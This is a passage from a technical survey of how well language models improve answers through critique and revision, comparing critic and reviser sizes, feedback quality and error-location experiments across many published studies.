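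Accuracy might even account for nearly the whole gap. If inaccurate feedback never led to a working program, then accurate feedback succeeded 56% of the time when it came from GPT-4 ($33.3/0.6$) and 58% of the time when it came from people ($52.6/0.9125$). But GPT-4 probably repaired some programs despite bad advice, in which case its accurate feedback succeeded somewhat less than 56% of the time, and other qualities of the human feedback mattered too. The researchers also judged accuracy only at a glance.

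The table also shows that, of GPT-4's 32 inaccurate pieces of feedback, 26 recommended a small change and none expressed doubt. Such feedback is more dangerous than a vague remark because it is easy to act on.

Current models write far better programs than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the 33% figure and the 40% inaccuracy rate are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it shows that many more repairs succeeded when the feedback was much more accurate and the reviser stayed the same.

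### Critics from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues, whose meeting-planning example illustrated the loop earlier, ran a much larger swap experiment in 2026. Using Qwen3 models of six sizes, they changed the size of the generator, the critic or the reviser and kept the other two at 32 billion parameters. The tasks were planning meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and filling in a missing sentence of a story, with between 320 and 500 examples per task.

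The middle columns of the table show the difference between the best and worst results as the size of one model changes. The last column shows the gain from the smallest critic over a *no-critique baseline*, in which the reviser revises the answer without a critique. It has two figures because Yang and colleagues averaged this gain once over generators of different sizes and once over revisers of different sizes.

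| Task | Generator size | Critic size | Reviser size | Gain from adding the 0.6B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

Changing the critic's size changed the results by 0.6 to 9 points, while changing the reviser's size changed them by 6 to 50. On every task except news summaries, adding the smallest critic improved the results by more than the largest difference between critic sizes. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should include a critic but use a small one.

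Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four sizes of Gemma 3, another family of open models. Critic size again mattered least, with a spread of 0.6 to 8 points. Reviser size no longer mattered most on every task, and generator size made a larger difference on three of the five.

The reviser has influence partly because it writes the final answer, while the critic only gives advice. A tiny reviser has to reproduce everything that a strong generator got right, and it can damage parts that the critic didn't criticise. In 12 of the 30 Qwen3 pipelines with different revisers, the final answer was worse than the generator's first answer. The same happened in 8 of 20 Gemma pipelines.

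Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures of the smallest reviser when it was paired with a generator and a critic of 32 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In the other 9, the reviser followed a misleading critique.

In all 50 cases, the 32-billion-parameter reviser did better than the other reviser with the same critique. The sample therefore contains no case in which a bad critique misled both revisers equally, which is where the critic is most clearly responsible. For this reason, the 18% figure should not be read as the share of all failures that critics cause.

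The large reviser ignored the nine misleading critiques and kept the original solutions. In the mathematical model, such a reviser has a low $h$, the share of false alarms after which it spoils the answer. When $h$ is close to zero, false alarms do little harm, so a critic that raises fewer of them helps little. All the critic swaps in the main experiment used this reviser, so the results may understate how much such a critic would help a reviser that follows bad advice more often. However, critic size also mattered little in the experiments where the largest models had 14 or 8 billion parameters.

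### Critic size and critic quality

The results of Yang and colleagues don't conflict with those of Olausson and colleagues, because the larger critics' critiques were not much more accurate. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques were not misleading, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. With 50 critiques sampled from each model, that is a difference of 3, which could easily be due to chance. Across the tasks, when the large critic was misleading, the small one usually was too. The large critic did write more complete critiques, because it found more of the errors.

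In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, making the critic fifty times as large barely changed how often its critiques were misleading. In the human-feedback experiment by Olausson and colleagues, the share of feedback that was not obviously inaccurate rose from 60% to 91%. The two studies graded feedback differently, but critique quality improved so much more in the second that this probably explains most of their disagreement. Yang and colleagues mostly tested the effect of a larger critic, not of better critiques.

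The more complete critiques should still have helped, at least on meeting planning, where missing one error means getting no credit. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviser doesn't always use the extra information to make better revisions. We can't tell from their data how much of the flat curve this explains, because the experimenters didn't control how much the critiques differed in completeness and accuracy.

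A cleaner test of quality keeps the critic's size fixed. In the CodeContests experiment by Xie and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Coder to write critiques improved the results, and the trained critic also beat GPT-4o, a more capable model overall. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to give better answers didn't bring a corresponding improvement in how well it verified them, even on the same task.

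The size experiment may have understated the benefit of a large critic for two reasons. Yang and colleagues capped every output at 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, which leaves little room to check a schedule or a puzzle step by step before commenting. They also stopped after one round, when a large difference in the ceiling can have little effect on accuracy. In the earlier example of a loop that starts at 40% accuracy, halving the false alarms raises the ceiling from 75% to 86%, but accuracy after one round only from 54% to 56%. But more rounds could also favour the small critic, by giving it another chance to find the errors it missed.

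### A weak critic for a stronger model

If a small critic is almost as useful as a large one, a weak model should be able to advise a stronger one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* before they trained the stronger model on a weak model's critiques. They argue that a critic can help without solving the problem or finding every error, as long as its advice isn't misleading. For example, it can point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking.

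Their tests covered competition mathematics (AIME), instruction following (IFEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). On AIME, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model advised an 8-billion-parameter one. On the other two, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini advised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Each attempt consisted of a first answer, one critique and one revision. The researchers ran 16 independent attempts at each problem to measure pass@16.

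| Test | Pass@1, no revision | Pass@1, weak critic | Pass@16, no revision | Pass@16, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |

On AIME, the critic solved only 40% of the problems alone, yet the stronger model's accuracy rose with the critic's advice. The increase was tiny, from 43 to 45 of the 60 problems on a single attempt. IFEval provides much stronger evidence.

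The comparison favours the loop because the strong model answers twice in each attempt with a critic and only once in each attempt without one. Comparing 8 revised attempts with 16 plain ones equalises the number of answers. The loop still leads by 10 points on IFEval (88.05 against 77.82) and by 2.5 on GPQA (86.36 against 83.84), but it falls slightly behind on AIME (85.00 against 86.67).

Jin and colleagues didn't include a no-critique baseline, so their results don't separate the effect of the critic's advice from the effect of a second pass. An additional experiment with Phi-4 gives some evidence on this. For each problem, the researchers picked one critique from the attempts already made and used it to revise all the first answers to that problem. They tried a "best" critique, after which a wrong answer had become right, a "worst" critique, after which a right answer had become wrong,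 and a critique picked at random.

| Critique used | IFEval, pass@1 | IFEval, pass@16 | GPQA, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 61.61 | 77.82 | 83.84 |
| Worst | 68.29 | 87.99 | 83.33 |
| Random | 71.29 | 88.54 | 87.37 |
| Best | 73.81 | 90.94 | 92.42 |
| Each answer's own | 72.11 | 90.76 | 90.40 |

On GPQA, the best critiques beat the worst by 9 points, which is the order one would expect if the quality of the critique matters. But critiques are labeled "best" or "worst" by the outcome of the revision, which also depends on the reviser and on luck. A sound critique counts as worst if the reviser got the correction wrong. Picking the best critique also requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have.

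On IFEval even the worst critiques beat no revision, by 7 points on a single attempt and by 10 over sixteen. This suggests that part of the gain comes from the second pass itself. Someone who rereads a list of explicit instructions will often notice one they forgot, whatever the comment that prompted the rereading, and a model may benefit in the same way. The inference isn't watertight, because some of the "worst" critiques may have been good ones, and some problems had no critique that fitted the description. (The pass@1 figures are also puzzling. A single attempt produces only one critique to pick from, so the three versions should score about the same. They do on GPQA, but not on IFEval.)

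On GPQA, the worst critiques brought no gain. A second pass evidently helps much less with difficult science questions than with forgotten instructions, so gains on the science questions have to come from the content of the critique. Yang and colleagues' no-critique baseline also suggests that critiques themselves help, since their smallest critic added 4 to 11 points beyond what a second pass achieved.

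### Advising and selecting

A weak critic can help a stronger model partly because the stronger model makes the final decision, so it can use the good advice and ignore the rest. When a weak model instead selects among finished answers, its mistakes go uncorrected because its choice is final.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026) measured how well models select from their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one of the eight was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the answer the model judged best was right on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that the model recovered 36% of the possible gain from selection, which implies that a random pick would have been right about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of its possible gain. Taking the most common of the eight answers didn't eliminate the shortfall.

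Jain then had a different model choose the answers. A verifier stronger than the generator raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the generator's own selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, that means three more solved and two fewer, so the experiment alone is weak evidence. But *Mind the Gap* (2024), an earlier study, found the same pattern across several families of models. It measures the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much a model's output improves after filtering or reweighting its answers by a model's judgement of them. When one model generated the answers and another judged them, the gap was larger with more capable judges and smaller with more capable generators.

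The mathematical model makes the difference between advising and selecting concrete. Imagine a critic that knows nothing and objects to half of all answers at random. As a selector it is useless, because picking answers at random gives the generator's average accuracy. As an adviser it can still help. Since it objects equally often to right and wrong answers, $d$ and $f$ cancel out of the ceiling:

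$$\frac{A^*}{1-A^*} = \frac{d}{f}\times\frac{r}{h} = \frac{r}{h}.$$

If the reviser repairs 30% of wrong answers after an objection and spoils 10% of right ones, the ceiling on accuracy is 75%. A loop that starts at 40% would reach 47% after one round. The critic only prompts the reviser to reconsider, and all of the gain comes from the reviser repairing wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones.

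This example understates the harm weak advisers can do, because it assumes that their objections don't affect how well the reviser thinks. A specific, confident but wrong critique can make the reviser less likely to find the real error and more likely to abandon a right answer, which lowers $r$ and raises $h$. Even without this effect, a loop that started above 75% accuracy would become less accurate.

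Results about selectors therefore don't carry over to advisers, or vice versa. Jain's weaker verifier made selection worse, but the same model might still have written useful critiques. Similarly, the success of weak critics on IFEval is no reason to let a weak model choose the final answer or decide when to stop. Deciding when to stop is also selection, because it determines which version of the answer the user receives.

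### Selecting when the work is hard to check

Mathematics answers can be checked against a key and programs against tests, but a critic of a research plan has to rely on its judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, each in response to a question that might motivate a project. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. Scores by researchers outside that discussion agreed with that preference 77% of the time.

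The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so almost none of the models was clearly better than chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. None of the other models tested this way improved consistently with extra effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so the ability to select research proposals has not simply grown along with general ability.

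Baig and colleagues found that showing the same two proposals in the opposite order shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its motivating question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

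A critic with this second weakness would push revisions toward matching the request more closely and miss that the plan wasn't worth carrying out. However, *TASTE* asks models only to choose, so it doesn't show whether their written comments would have helped the researchers improve a proposal.

The human score also reflects discussions between paired researchers, which the models didn't have. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when the researcher was strongly confident, and requiring a two-point difference raised it further. On the forum LessWrong, one of *TASTE*'s creators granted that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". The benchmark therefore shows that models trail a careful human procedure, but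 not that they trail a single expert giving a quick opinion.

Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems in AI. Each model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model used those results to plan the next experiments. Comparing models this way resembles swapping critics, because each model affects the outcome only through its instructions to the same coding agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human expert on each problem with less than half the computation for experiments, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models in *TasteVal* can change course after a failed experiment, but *TASTE* gives them no feedback when they misjudge a proposal.

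## Experiments with near-perfect feedback

A critic with the answer key always judges correctly whether an answer is right. If problems remain unsolved after repeated critique, then the critic misdiagnosed the error, the critic suggested a bad fix, or the reviser failed to use good feedback. A critic can know that the answer is 1/2 and still be wrong about which step of a solution failed. These experiments therefore need a second stage, in which someone reads the critiques from the unsolved problems and judges their quality.

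Jiang and colleagues did both, testing five revisers on nine tasks. The revisers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering. The tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and in base 16. Each reviser had up to ten attempts at a problem and saw all its earlier answers with the feedback on them.

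The experiments used three grades of feedback. The lowest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the reviser criticised its own answer while it could see the correct one, along with a worked solution if the dataset had one. For the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same information. The researchers told the critic not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked it wherever it still appeared, including the letter of the correct option on multiple-choice questions. The filter left most intermediate steps visible.

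### What better feedback achieved

The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4.1 mini's critiques added to the final accuracy, compared with the bare verdict.

| Reviser | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. AIME has 30 problems, so Maverick's gain on it amounts to just eight problems, but every model gained. The verdicts were equally accurate in both conditions, so the content of the critiques must have made the difference. A critic that knows only whether an answer is correct is therefore far from the best possible critic.

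Accuracy still levelled off after the first few rounds. After ten attempts, even the best models were 15 to 25 points below their target accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall *feedback friction*.

### How they set the target

The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that makes use of all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues print no formula, but their description implies that it counts the solved problems plus the unsolved ones that they blame on resistance to feedback:

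$$\text{target} = A_{10} + s\,(1-A_{10}).$$

Here $A_{10}$ is the accuracy after ten attempts and $s$ is the share of unsolved problems labelled as resistance. If a model solves 80% of problems and $s$ is 70%, the target is 94% and the gap is 14 points. On this reading, the gap is the share of all problems labelled as resistance, so it is only as reliable as the labels and isn't separate evidence of resistance.

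OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini labeled the failures of the two Claude models. In each cell below, the first figure is for Claude 3.7 and the second for the version with extended thinking. The few remaining failures had other causes, such as formatting.

| Task | Did the critic have worked solutions? | Resistance | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Yes | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| GPQA | Yes | 100%, 85.7% | 0%, 14.3% |
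| TriviaQA | No | 72.4%, 71.7% | 25.0%, 28.3% |
| MMLU Pro | No | 64.6%, 62.8% | 28.0%, 30.8% |

Resistance is the largest category everywhere. But where the critic had only the final answer, poor feedback still accounted for a quarter or more of the failures, so "near-perfect" describes the feedback on AIME and GPQA much better than on the other two. Unfortunately, the figures for AIME and GPQA also rest on very few failures. (85.7% and 14.3% are what one gets from six cases and one case out of seven.)

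Two people checked the labels on a random sample of 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, also tried as a labeller, reached 78% agreement. This is good evidence that o4-mini applied the categories as a person would, but weaker evidence that the categories are the right ones. o4-mini could choose from six labels, including one for problems too complicated for the model, but the published results have only three categories, and the paper doesn't explain where the "too complicated" cases went. On AIME the "other" category is empty, which suggests that those cases were counted as resistance. o4-mini also read only the first five rounds.

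### Unwilling or unable

Some failures do look like resistance in the ordinary sense. One problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the region near the centre is a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The critique correctly explained that the boundary consists of perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners, which are generally slanted lines. This is nearly the full solution, since each bisector cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, making the answer 1/2. Scout said that its understanding had changed, repeated the point about slanted lines, and answered 1/4 again. Revisers typically agreed with feedback in this way, and when the researchers asked whether they understood it and would update, they said yes more than 95% of the time.

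Another published example of resistance is much less convincing. An MMLU question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Scout kept choosing wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties, although the answer key lists a different crop. GPT-4.1 mini advised it to review the historical timeline but gave no fact that counted against wheat. Histories of the Green Revolution usually do start with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so Scout had good reason to keep its answer.

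The multiplication tasks suggest that the models failed because they couldn't do the work, rather than because they resisted feedback. In base 10, the feedback left out the partial products, and both Claude models still reached near-perfect accuracy. In base 16, the feedback included the partial products and left out only the final sum, but no model got above 20%. The models probably couldn't add reliably in base 16, since they are unlikely to accept correction in one number system and refuse it in the other. However, Jiang and colleagues note that the critic was also weak in base 16, which made its feedback worse.

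The multiple-choice tasks give the clearest evidence that the revising models themselves limited the gains. GPQA has four options per question, so a model could have solved every question by ruling out rejected answers, however bad the critique. Yet Maverick, given ten attempts and told only whether each answer was correct, left about 14% of the questions unsolved. Models tended to keep choosing the same one or two options. Better feedback might have helped with the unsolved GPQA questions, but it wasn't necessary to solve them.

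### Remedies and explanations

Because the models were repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues tried to make them vary their answers. They first raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, by 0.15 each round. The answers became more diverse but hardly more accurate. They then drew 25 answers per round, discarded any that the model had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on every task they tried, but still not to the target.

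A GPQA question has at most three wrong options, so a model that failed ten times must have repeated a wrong answer at least seven times. Under the discard rule, it could repeat an answer only when all 25 sampled answers had already been tried. Unless formatting errors interfered, each remaining failure therefore involved at least 175 sampled answers with no new option among them.

Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to explain the models' resistance to feedback, since the popularity of the people and things in PopQA questions showed no consistent relation to improvement. Longer problems didn't produce more resistance either. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, though from a lower starting accuracy. Particular questions don't explain the resistance on GPQA, where 29 questions went unsolved by at least one of the three Llama models but only two went unsolved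 by all three. On AIME, all three failed on 5 of 14 such questions, so the difficulty of the problems may explain more of the resistance there.

Confidence is more complicated, and the paper's versions disagree about it. One abstract lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out, while Jiang and colleagues write in the conference abstract that confidence predicts resistance. The data favour the second version. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by final answer, and computed the *semantic entropy*

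$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. It is zero if all the answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Near zero, feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers. At high entropy it fixed 40% to 80%. But the model had already read the feedback when it produced these samples. Low entropy on an unsolved question therefore means that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer after feedback, which is close to the definition of resistance. The measure identifies stuck questions well without explaining why they are stuck.

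Another possible explanation is that the models had too little space to think. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on their answers to multiple-choice questions. When replies were too short for the models to finish reasoning, suppressing their tendency to give up right answers also suppressed their ability to correct wrong ones. With more room, the two were no longer linked in this way, and self-correction became the larger effect in most settings. Limited space can't explain everything Jiang and colleagues saw, because Claude 3.7 with extended thinking also levelled off.

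### What the experiment could not show

Jiang and colleagues stopped the loop at the first correct answer, so a model could change its answer after every objection without ever abandoning a correct one, and any persistence looked like a defect. When a critic also objects to correct answers, persistence helps the model keep them.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that does not resist feedback but still seldom corrects its mistakes. The researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if the critic objected every round, accuracy would fall towards 16% to 21%. Even with a critic that had the answer key, the model would improve slowly, because it responds to criticism by changing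 its answer but seldom finds the right one.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* separates the two benefits of a perfect verdict, keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. The researchers truthfully told models whether each answer was right or wrong, and nothing else. Models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. The strongest models also corrected a good number of wrong answers, while the weaker ones corrected few and benefited mainly from keeping their right answers. Under the protocol of Jiang and colleagues, every model keeps its right answers automatically, so the protocol measures only the correction of wrong ones.

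### Newer models

The revisers in *Feedback Friction* date from early 2025 or before. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026). It paired thirteen open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, in every combination of critic and reviser. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI, and puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages from Linguini. Again, each reviser had up to ten attempts and stopped at the first correct one.

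In the main experiment, the critics didn't know the answers. The choice of reviser explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between pairs, and the choice of critic explained 1% to 13%. The range of models inflates the reviser's share somewhat, since the smallest Llama gained almost nothing on the puzzles even with its best critic. With the same reviser, gains still differed by 9 to 16 points between the best and worst critics.

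Cupiał and colleagues then gave the correct answers to critics from the Gemma 4 family, and used Gemma 4 models as revisers too. Accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI. In mathematics, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving the critic a full worked solution was no better than giving it the bare answer. In programming, where the critic could already see test results, a reference solution added about one point. Knowing the answer therefore helps a great deal where the critic would otherwise not know what was wrong, and little elsewhere. Even with an informed critic, more than half the puzzles stayed unsolved. These averages include small revisers, however, and the strongest pairs of critic and reviser did much better.

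Cupiał and colleagues conclude that using feedback is a different skill from solving problems at the first attempt. In their main example, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B in programming, at 68% against 57.5%, but finished behind it, at about 81% against 91%. However, Gemma also gained 27 points from revising without any feedback, while GPT-OSS gained only 9. Most of the difference in improvement therefore came from retrying, and the feedback itself added only a few more points for Gemma than for GPT-OSS.

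Proprietary models also sometimes fail to follow clear feedback. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), GPT-5.2 received feedback that its refusal of a request had to be explicitly based on the user's gender. The model reworded the refusal each time but kept citing the user's netball team, and it failed the same criterion five times. *Seq@K* also found many revisions that addressed every point of the feedback but still failed because they broke something that had been right.

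*RefineBench* (2025) seems to contradict these results. On 1,000 problems from 11 domains, proprietary models and open models with more than 70 billion parameters reached near-perfect answers within five turns when they received targeted feedback. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and improved by only 1.8 points. The results probably differ because the feedback did. *RefineBench* grades answers against a checklist, so telling a model which item it missed is close to telling it what to add. The critics in *Feedback Friction* had to describe an error without revealing the answer, so the model still had to solve the problem itself.

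The size of the model making the revisions matters even when the feedback identifies the problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of user-raised issues without seeing the users' comments and 89% with them. A small model resolved 26% without the comments and 53% with them. The small model gained more from the comments but still left nearly half the issues unresolved.

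### Training the reviser to use feedback

If the limit comes partly from a missing skill, training should raise it. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, point to earlier evidence that common methods of training chat models may reduce their ability to use feedback. In that case, some of the models' resistance to feedback is a side effect of training that developers could undo.

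In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a teacher model commenting on its attempts. They then measured its success on tasks outside mathematics, also with a teacher. As a control, they trained the same model on single attempts.

| Task | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained on exchanges with a teacher |
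|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |

This result is persuasive because the control, ordinary training on mathematics, did nothing for the other tasks, while training with a teacher helped on all three. It removed about a quarter of the failures on Linguini, but only 6% on Codeforces and 4% on ARC-AGI, so most failures remained. Some of the gain could reflect better retrying. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this less likely, since it found that practice over several turns with only basic feedback brought little benefit.

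The largest effect comes from robotics. In *RoboThink* (2026), an AI agent watches a robot whose movements drift from its commands and sends written feedback to the policy, the model that controls the motion. Without feedback, the policy succeeded 9% and 42% of the time in two test conditions. Adding the feedback to its instructions lowered its success rates to 0% and 16%. After the researchers trained the policy to act on the feedback, it succeeded 87% and 84% of the time, while similar training without the feedback text left it at 0% and 22%. Gains this large are unlikely for text, because a motion policy is initially far less able to follow written criticism than a chat model is. But the experiment also shows how the limit can shift from the policy's ability to use feedback to the accuracy of the feedback itself. When the researchers compared ten agents as the source of feedback, the robot's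 success under drift rose with the agents' accuracy.

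## Finding the error versus suggesting the repair

In *Feedback Friction*, written critiques led to more repairs than bare verdicts did. Besides the verdict, a critique can locate the error, explain it, or propose a change, and any of these could explain the benefit.

Here is an example in which the same wrong solution receives each part in turn. A shop reduces a coat by 20% and then by another £10, and a customer pays £70. A model works out the original price in three steps:

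1. Before the £10 reduction, the coat cost £80.
2. The discount was 20% of £80, which is £16.
3. The original price was £80 + £16 = £96.

The right answer is £100, because the 20% applies to the original price.

| Part of the critique | Comment | Work left for the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "£96 is wrong." | Find the wrong step, understand the error and correct it |
| Location | "The first error is in step 2." | Understand the error and correct it |
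| Explanation | "The 20% is a share of the original price, not of £80." | Choose the right calculation and do it |
| Repair suggestion | "Divide £80 by 0.8." | Do one division |

The location and the explanation together make up the diagnosis. Each comment leaves the reviser less to do than the one before, but it takes more knowledge to write and can do more damage if it is wrong. If the critic suggests dividing £70 by 0.8 and then adding £10, a reviser that follows the suggestion will answer £97.50. Given only the verdict, the reviser might have found the error itself.

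### Finding the wrong step

Early evidence suggested that models' main difficulty was finding the error. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle. They asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the errors were.

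Models raised more false alarms on solutions without mistakes when asked about each step separately, probably because each additional check is another chance to report an error wrongly.

To test correction separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of its error, without any explanation or advice. The model replaced the wrong step with a different one and continued from there. In the control, it restarted from a random step.

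| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

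Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes, not correcting them. Restarting from the true location of the mistake fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random location. But 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, and on four of the five tasks a random location achieved about half of the gain or slightly more.

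Some right answers were spoiled because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly. On shuffled objects, the rates in the table imply a ceiling of 87%, so a model that started at 99% would become less accurate even with perfect information about its errors. (The spoiling rate there is rough, since it comes from only 45 right answers.)

These models are several generations old, so the 52.9% is not a reliable estimate for current ones. However, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that newer models also had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution, even with access to a reference solution. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* measured error detection and error correction separately and found that which one is the bottleneck depends on the task and the model.

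### Explaining what is wrong

A critic may judge correctly that an answer is flawed without being able to explain the flaw. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having a model write two answers to each question, then choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people or a program checked the criticisms, and the researchers took the answer with the less severe valid criticism.

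Selecting outputs by the model's bare judgement worked better on summaries and a logic task, while using its written criticisms worked better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap didn't shrink in larger models, which suggests that they had relevant knowledge they didn't put into words. However, Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might also recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often attract criticism. It would then judge the summary correctly without having noticed any particular flaw.

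They also had models revise summaries with and without a critique. Revisions with a critique were better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, so a typical critique did not help.

In one of their examples, a summary gives a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the game is Minecraft. When something is missing, the diagnosis is nearly the same as the repair suggestion. In the coat problem, though, a reviser told that step 2 is wrong must still work out the right calculation.

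A correct verdict is also a poor sign that the rest of the critique is good. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from an older benchmark that scores critiques only by their verdicts.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

By these figures, 68% of the critiques with a correct verdict were good, compared with 78% of those with a wrong one, so a correct verdict did not indicate a better critique.

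Scores for the text of a critique can also miss important differences. In *CriticEval* (2024), the open model InternLM2-20B revised answers using either its own feedback or feedback written by people. On tasks with objective answers, the two kinds of feedback had similar quality scores (7.53 for the model's and 8.00 for the human feedback), but the corrections scored 10.33 with the model's feedback and 50.50 with the human feedback.

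*RealCritic* scores a critique by whether the correction that follows it is right. Researchers also use this measure as a reward when training critics. Because one model writes both the critique and the correction, it can score well by ignoring the given solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with careful prompts and checks on the output.

Their results show little sign that the critiques helped. When the models criticised and corrected other models' solutions, half of which were already right, four of the six ended up less accurate than when they solved the problems from scratch. When they criticised their own solutions, five of the six became less accurate, by 1.8 to 5.1 points on average.

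The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gained 3.3 points on average. But its first answers were far worse than any other model's on two of the eight tasks, where it gained 19 and 24 points. On the other six, it lost an average of 2.9 points. On those two tasks, the second pass may have fixed problems such as incomplete or badly formatted answers rather than faulty reasoning.

### Removing one part at a time

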